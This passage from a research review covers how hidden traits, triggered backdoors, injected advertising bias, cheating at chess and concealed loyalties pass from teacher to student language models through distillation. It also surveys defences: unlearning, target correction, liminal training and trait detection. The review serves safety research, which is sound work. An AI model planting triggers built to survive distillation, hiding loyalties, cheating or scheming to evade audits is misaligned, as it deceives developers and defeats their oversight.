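Three students then trained on the teacher's probabilities over 100,000 number sequences. They cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games on average (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%) and won 43.2%. The original model cheated in 10.9% of games. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself. Each rate comes from 64 games, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

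The original model's 10.9% shows that it already tended to cheat, and training on the numbers strengthened that tendency. Because the teacher's cheating came from a single steering vector, the result also fits Blank and colleagues' explanation. In that respect it resembles the animal preferences, although cheating at chess takes many steps of reasoning and action and has more serious consequences than naming a favourite animal.

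### What probabilities add

The teacher's probabilities carried the arbitrary function when sampled tokens did not, which matters because pre-training distillation uses probabilities. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a hidden trait raises the chance of some token from 1.0% to 1.1%. The teacher's probabilities show this increase immediately. In sampled text, the typical sampling error is larger than the increase until about 10,000 draws.

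In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then trained students on number sequences or on answers to ordinary questions, with no examples of the planted behaviour. Students trained on tokens sampled from the teacher refused 1.72% of triggered requests, about the same as the 2.19% for untrained models. Students trained on the teacher's token probabilities refused 20.47% on average. The highest rate was 85.5%, with a trigger designed to survive distillation.

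This experiment is more relevant to pre-training distillation because the researchers trained all of the students' weights and used pure distillation (α = 1) at a temperature of 1. The type of text also mattered: the average was 9.9% for probabilities over number sequences and 31.0% for probabilities over answers to questions. Smaller students inherited less. For one trigger, a student of the teacher's size refused 85.5% of triggered requests, while a smaller Gemma student refused 56.5%. Most results come from a single run.

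A general skill seems to pass through sampled tokens more easily than a trigger does. In the same study, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 56.3% on a school science test after training on number sequences from a larger teacher that had been trained on similar questions, and 47.4% when the teacher had not. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that this kind of training changes a teacher's output on all inputs, whereas a backdoor changes little until the trigger appears.

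The transfer of broad misbehaviour also depends on the type of target. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on narrow sets of bad examples, which gave them a tendency toward harmful answers. With harmless prompts, students picked up this tendency more strongly from the teacher's probabilities than from its sampled text. Again, teacher and student started from the same model.

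### Triggers that don't pass

Other studies found no such transfer. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors that make a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests. After distillation on the teachers' output probabilities over clean data, the students gave harmful answers to fewer than 6% of triggered requests. Five of the teachers gave harmful answers to only 10–37% of these requests, so their students had little harmful behaviour to inherit. The sixth teacher answered 93.3% harmfully, but its student did so for only 2.0%. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found no transfer of a triggered refusal in three model families when the student's training prompts never contained the trigger.

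The way researchers count refusals may explain part of the disagreement. Sumit and colleagues counted only the exact sentence they had planted. Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to recognise any refusal, and report that exact matching would have given all their students a score of zero. The counting method can't explain De Muri and colleagues' result, because they also used a language model as the judge. Their planted behaviour was probably harder to pass on because it conflicted with the student's safety training, whereas chat models refuse readily.

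When the student's data does contain the trigger, the advantage of probabilities is often smaller:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger or task in the student's data | Sampled tokens | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary function (Dubiński and colleagues) | No | R² of 0.00 | R² of 0.38 |
| Triggered refusal (Mansurov and colleagues) | No | 1.7% | 20.5% |
| Triggered refusal in Qwen (Sumit and colleagues) | In 5% of prompts | 62% | 95%, with sampled tokens |
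| Triggered harmful answers (Fu, Zheng and colleagues) | In 2% of prompts | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The last row comes from *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The difference between 56.7% and 61.7% is within the variation between runs. On-policy distillation transferred more of the behaviour, reaching 89.2%.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the planted refusal for triggered prompts. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from 150 such examples and refused 87–93% of requests that ended with the trigger. A developer who compared only teacher and student would have blamed the teacher for a backdoor these students could learn from the data alone. The smallest student, Qwen, did need its teacher to learn the backdoor, and refused about 10% of triggered requests without one.

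A student's trigger can also differ from its teacher's. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse when the trigger came at the end of a request often also refused when it came in the middle. Their students mostly refused only when it came at the end, where it had appeared in their own training data. Testing the students with the trigger in the middle would have made them look much safer than they were.

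### Bias in ordinary answers

A teacher's fault can also pass openly, in the answers it writes. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, planted a habit of advertising a fictitious company in a Gemma 2 teacher with 9 billion parameters. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers. In one version, the teacher advertised only when it summarised product reviews:

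| Where the model advertised | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Habit limited to reviews: review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Habit limited to reviews: other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| General habit: kinds of task in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| General habit: kinds of task new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that students amplify the bias. The rise is within the variation between runs for review summaries, but far exceeds it on new tasks. A likely reason is that about two thirds of the answers the student trained on contained an advertisement, so advertising looked like a normal part of answering. Training on probabilities as well raised the rates by only up to about 4 points, probably because the advertisements were already in the text.

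A teacher can also pass on a disposition through correct answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each teacher's answers and tested it on scenarios in which an AI manager has to choose between its objective and someone's safety. The student avoided harm in 31% of scenarios after learning from the teacher more willing to accept harm, and in 59% after learning from the other.

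Students built on models from two other companies shifted in the same directions, so the effect didn't require the teacher and student to share a base model. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and one of that teacher's three students hardly changed. Standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the change.

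In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), students trained on filtered answers from a model instructed to do harm secretly showed no more of that trait than control students did, though each student was trained only once, with LoRA.

### Triggers in pre-training distillation

No published experiment appears to have planted a trigger in a teacher and then trained a randomly initialised student on the teacher's probabilities. All the students above were already pre-trained.

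The mixture formula suggests that the outcome would depend on how often the trigger occurs in the corpus. Female names are common in ordinary text, so if a name made the teacher more likely to predict French on a web page, the student would train on that change millions of times and inherit a fraction α of it. If the teacher followed the rule only in conversation, its probabilities on web pages might hardly change. The student could then learn the rule only through side effects on other tokens, as in the experiments with numbers.

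A trigger's rarity is less reassuring in pre-training than in fine-tuning, because the student sees far more data. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would occur about 2,000 times in the 2 trillion tokens used to train the smaller Gemma 2 student. Sumit and colleagues cite evidence that the number of triggered examples matters more than their share of the data. But that evidence comes from training directly on bad examples, so it may not apply to training on a teacher's probabilities.

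### Reward-seeking, scheming and secret loyalties

Dubiński and colleagues chose artificial tasks because serious misalignment is hard to bring out and measure reliably. They describe their results as proof that complex traits can pass from teacher to student, and don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Some features of their setups made transfer easier, such as the shared base model and the use of LoRA on attention layers alone. Real distillation could make transfer easier in other ways, because it uses much more data, some of which may relate directly to the trait.

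The chess experiment comes closest to reward-seeking, but its teacher cheated in nearly every game, and the researchers measured cheating only in chess. A reward-seeking model would cheat on many kinds of task, but only when it expected to gain by it. The French rule shows that a student can inherit a condition along with a behaviour, though the student showed the behaviour at about a quarter of the teacher's rate. Nobody has shown a student inheriting both a general aim and the judgement about when to act on it.

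A secret loyalty, in which a model covertly favours a person or government, has more in common with the advertising habit. Both can be limited to certain subjects, and Chaudhari and colleagues' student inherited that limit exactly. It is less clear whether a student would also inherit the secrecy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, distilled 14 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Students that shared their teacher's base model admitted the behaviours 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the teachers and 18% for students with a different base model. Knowledge of the behaviours seems to have passed to the students with the same base model more readily than the habit of hiding them.

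Scheming means behaving well during tests to pursue other aims later. It depends on being able to tell a test from real use. Prasanna and colleagues report that no existing test model reliably evades audits by scheming, so researchers lack a suitable teacher for testing whether scheming carries over to a student. A small student might inherit such a teacher's aims without the ability to conceal them, which would make it easier to catch than the teacher, but this is still a conjecture.

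## Tests of ways to keep faults from passing

To keep a teacher's faults from passing to the student, a developer can change the teacher, the text and targets, the student's training, or the finished student. Researchers have tried methods of all four kinds, but almost always with students that were already pre-trained. The main exception is a method that removes an ability from the teacher before distillation.

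### Cleaning the teacher

Unlearning is further training that suppresses a chosen ability in a finished model. A few steps of fine-tuning usually bring the ability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the suppressed model into a fresh student makes the ability much harder to restore.

In one experiment they pre-trained a model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and then set out to remove the Korean:

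1. They briefly trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text, while keeping its English intact. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what even guessing across the vocabulary would give. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.
2. They used this model as the teacher for a student of the same size with random weights. The student trained on the original mix of English and Korean, with forward KL.
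3. They attacked both models by fine-tuning them on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and counted the most successful attempt.

The teacher relearned Korean quickly. The student took much longer, and with some unlearning methods it was nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

The student trained on Korean text throughout but didn't learn the language, because the loss was pure distillation and the teacher's targets on that text contained almost no information. Under the mixture formula, an α of 0.9 would have given the actual Korean tokens a tenth of the weight, and the student would probably have learned some Korean from them. A lower α protects the student from most faults because the text corrects the teacher's errors, but here the fault is in the text, so a lower α would expose the student to it.

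Lee and colleagues also showed why the new weights matter. They trained two students to match the outputs of an English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost perfectly, but the student that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster in a relearning attack. Its weights still held the language, although its outputs no longer showed it. A student made by pruning the teacher, like Llama 3.2 or Minitron, would therefore probably keep some of what unlearning had hidden.

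The teacher's quality still limits the result. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, the best unlearning method lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Another method lowered it to 62%, and its student resisted the attack less well. *DUET* (2026) reports that distilling from a model that had unlearned too aggressively badly damaged the student's general knowledge.

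Training from random weights requires a full pre-training run. To use less compute, Lee and colleagues mixed the suppressed model's weights with random noise and repaired the result by distillation. More noise made the removal more durable but the repair longer. The strongest setting was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered text, at 60–80% of the compute. That figure compares training steps, so it seems to leave out the compute for running the teacher. A teacher of the same size would add about a third to the compute for each step, which could cancel most of the reduction. The method still needed labels for only 0.01% of the corpus.

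The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers tried to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. The knowledge became harder to restore, but MMLU scores fell by about 5%, and the trade-off between the two was no better than with other methods. Their budget limited repair training to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what the model was originally trained on. When they added as much noise as they had to the small models, MMLU fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

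The small experiments do use distillation during pre-training. But unlearning requires examples of what to remove, so it can't help with a fault nobody has noticed.

### Filtering the text and correcting the targets

In post-training distillation, an obvious precaution is to delete any teacher answer that mentions the unwanted trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain why this leaves a signal behind. For an answer r from a teacher with a biased system prompt, they define the preference gap

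G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

where the average is over several neutral prompts. Averaged over the biased teacher's answers, G equals the average KL divergence from the biased distribution to the neutral ones. It is therefore positive unless the bias changes nothing about the answers, whatever they are about. Deleting the answers that mention owls changes this average, but it doesn't make the remaining answers neutral.

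In Liu and colleagues' tests, an example's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. A filter that checks one answer at a time is therefore poorly suited to catching an effect that shows up mostly across many examples. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a trait can become easier to detect in the student as the amount of filtered data grows, which is a bad sign for filtering at the scale of pre-training.

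Filtering the text helps even less in pre-training distillation, because the teacher's signal is in the targets. Deleting every page about bears wouldn't stop a biased teacher from giving "bear" too much probability on other pages. The experiments with planted preferences showed that removing the trait's words from the loss reduces transfer, but the developer has to know which words to remove.

Hu and colleagues propose correcting the targets instead. Their method, Iterative Calibration and Learning (IterCaL), is for a developer who can check answers to some questions but not to the ones the student is meant to learn. It keeps an adjustable copy of the teacher and repeats five steps:

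1. The teacher answers a checkable question. At a random position, the method compares the teacher's next token with one from the student.
2. A pre-trained reference model picks one of the two tokens and finishes the answer from there.
3. A checker gives the answer a score R between 0 and 1. The method accepts the answer with probability exp((R − 1)/λ), where λ sets how strict it is. At λ = 0.5, it accepts every perfect answer and about 14% of those that score 0.
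4. If the method accepts the answer, it adjusts the copy of the teacher toward the chosen token.
5. The student takes a training step toward the adjusted copy on the questions that the developer can't check.

Hu and colleagues proved that a student trained with this method converges to the best model its design allows. A student trained to match the original teacher directly can keep a constant error, even when that teacher is better than any possible student. Like the residual correction described earlier, the method uses the teacher without treating its probabilities as the final target.

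The proof assumes that the same adjustments are right for both sets of questions. This is plausible for a general bias, such as confusing a country's capital with its largest city. Checking answers about Australia could then also correct answers about Turkey. An isolated false belief would remain. The support for the method is theoretical and concerns post-training, so how much capability a model would lose is unknown. Ordinary pre-training text has no answers to score, so a developer would have to change the method to use it there.

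### Holding the student back early in training

Liminal training acts on the student. It assumes that the student starts as a base model without the trait, and keeps it close to that model early on, when much of the unwanted drift may occur. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, minimise

L = L_answers + λ(t) · KL(base model ‖ student)

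where L_answers is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers. The second term penalises the student for predicting differently from the base model at each token of those answers, with both distributions at a temperature of 2. Its weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to 0 over the other two. The student can therefore move away from the base model more freely as training goes on.

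The researchers tested five chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A teacher with a favourite animal wrote number sequences or worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and a filter removed mentions of the animal. Teacher and student always had the same base model, and the students used LoRA. These are the changes after training on the maths solutions, in percentage points, with the animal's probability averaged over the course of training:

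| Student | Animal, ordinary training | Animal, liminal training | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +1.1 | 0.0 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +1.0 | −0.1 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.3 | −0.1 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.9 | +0.3 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +13.3 | +4.1 | +23.9 | +25.4 |
| Average | +3.3 | +0.9 | +23.0 | +22.2 |

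On average, liminal training kept nearly all of the gain in maths, though Llama lost about a fifth of it. Gemma accounts for four fifths of the average trait transfer, so the other models had little transfer to prevent. The number sequences are a better test for Qwen2.5 7B, where the animal gained 9.1 points with ordinary training and 0.1 with liminal training. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some of the student's layers were both less reliable.

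The method also worked on a trait that was visible in the text. Qwen2.5 1.5B trained on maths solutions that a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had written in French. With ordinary training, the student answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time, and its GSM8K score rose from 29.3% to 59.1%. With liminal training, it used French 5.5% of the time, the same as before training, and scored 51.8%, keeping about three quarters of the gain. Applying the penalty only in the last pass was worse on both measures, with 39.1% French and a GSM8K score of 42.0%.

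The researchers couldn't reliably produce subliminal misalignment in these models, so they have no evidence that liminal training prevents it. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, the same idea barely reduced the transfer.

Nobody appears to have tried liminal training in pre-training distillation. It can't be applied directly, because a student with random weights has no sensible earlier behaviour to stay close to. The developer could instead keep the student close to an undistilled model of the same size, but that would require a second pre-training run. Mid-training is a more natural place to try it, because the student already has a base model.

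Liu and colleagues' alternative restricts only the student's shift toward a particular trait. They measure this shift on a fixed set of test prompts and add a penalty only if it leaves a narrow range. In Qwen2.5 7B, this cut malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to achieve the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The method did reduce accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, by about 4 points in the tests with animals. It also requires the developer to know the trait in advance, and the tests covered only fine-tuning with LoRA.

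### Finding an unknown trait afterwards

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for a teacher's trait without knowing what it is. One teacher generates several datasets on different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. They assume that the teacher's trait changes the weights in much the same way in every copy, while the changes from learning useful skills vary with the task.

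Suppose the three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill, so the trait now has the larger value. The method does this for all directions at once, using the inverse of the covariance matrix.

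The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten tasks and animal preferences. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In every case they could remove the preference while maintaining performance on the task. When they greatly strengthened the direction instead, the student mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait.

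The method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. A skill that every task needs equally could also be mistaken for a trait. To use the method in pre-training distillation, a developer would have to train several students from the same starting weights on different text, which would be expensive except at a small scale. No one seems to have tried this, or tested the method on a trait that appears only after a trigger.

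### Whether later tuning removes an inherited trait

Most released models go through instruction tuning, and often reinforcement learning, after pre-training. To test directly whether this removes inherited faults, researchers would need to give the same later tuning to students pre-trained with and without a faulty teacher. No one appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from chat models and from faults that arose in other ways.

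Some effects of pre-training survive a great deal of later tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on text that portrayed AI in different ways. It reports that models given positive portrayals stayed better aligned than baselines after identical tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

The type of tuning also affects which faults are reduced. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tracks advice that loses sight of the user's goal through the training of OLMo-2 7B. The rate of one form of this fault was 52.3% in the base model, stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning, and fell to 13.8% after training on preferred answers. Another form became less common mostly during supervised fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that either stage will fix a given fault.

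Later training can also hide a trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, taught Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers from the model before it. The first teachers named owls in every answer. The first students named them in 56% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21%.

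When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test prompt. Adding a student's shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A test that finds no sign of a trait therefore doesn't prove that the trait is gone. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because they produced a lot of usable data, so the rates may overstate how well traits usually survive.

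Further training can reverse a trait. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, briefly trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, then continued with data that didn't come from that teacher. Across 42 ordinary continuations, the earlier exposure raised the model's preference for owls in 29 and lowered it in 13. Part of the signal survived in the optimiser's running average of past gradients. Each continuation lasted only eight updates, so it's unclear what would happen over a full tuning run.

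On this evidence, later tuning is most likely to help with a fault the developer knows about and trains against. Even then, a model can stop displaying an ability but still have it, as Lee and colleagues' attacks show.

### Practical checks for distilled models

Developers save the most compute by finding a teacher's faults before they store its logits for many students. By the usual rule of thumb, running an 8-billion-parameter teacher over 100 billion tokens takes nearly as much compute as training a 3-billion-parameter student on them. If developers find a fault afterwards, they have to repeat that run and retrain every student that used the logits. The audit should cover the teacher's probabilities on a sample of the actual training corpus as well as its answers to questions.

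A student can have faults that its teacher doesn't, so each student needs its own tests, with different system prompts and any triggers the developer suspects. The tests are worth repeating after each stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that matched on refusals, instruction-following and capability after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged under identical preference training.

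Of these checks, only a baseline trained without the teacher can show whether distillation caused a fault. The baseline should go through the same later tuning as the student. Training it at full size could double the number of training runs, so a smaller matched pair of student and baseline may be more practical. Most companies can't use placebo teachers like those in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* because they have no version of their teacher that lacks only the fault.

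Without a baseline, a developer could easily attribute a fault to the wrong model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's tendency to give in to some opinions and not others forms mostly during post-training. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that even neutral data, from a teacher with no favourite animal, shifted the probabilities the model gave to animals, most of all for those it already named often.

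Developers should also record which model taught which, including the exact checkpoint, the starting weights, the text, the mixing weight and any truncation of the logits. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct part of this later. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) detects the influence of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in two distilled models and in all twelve of their descendants that it tested. But such a resemblance doesn't identify the logits or settings that a developer used. The record should also include models that only graded the student, because in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's traits reached the student through the judge's scores alone.
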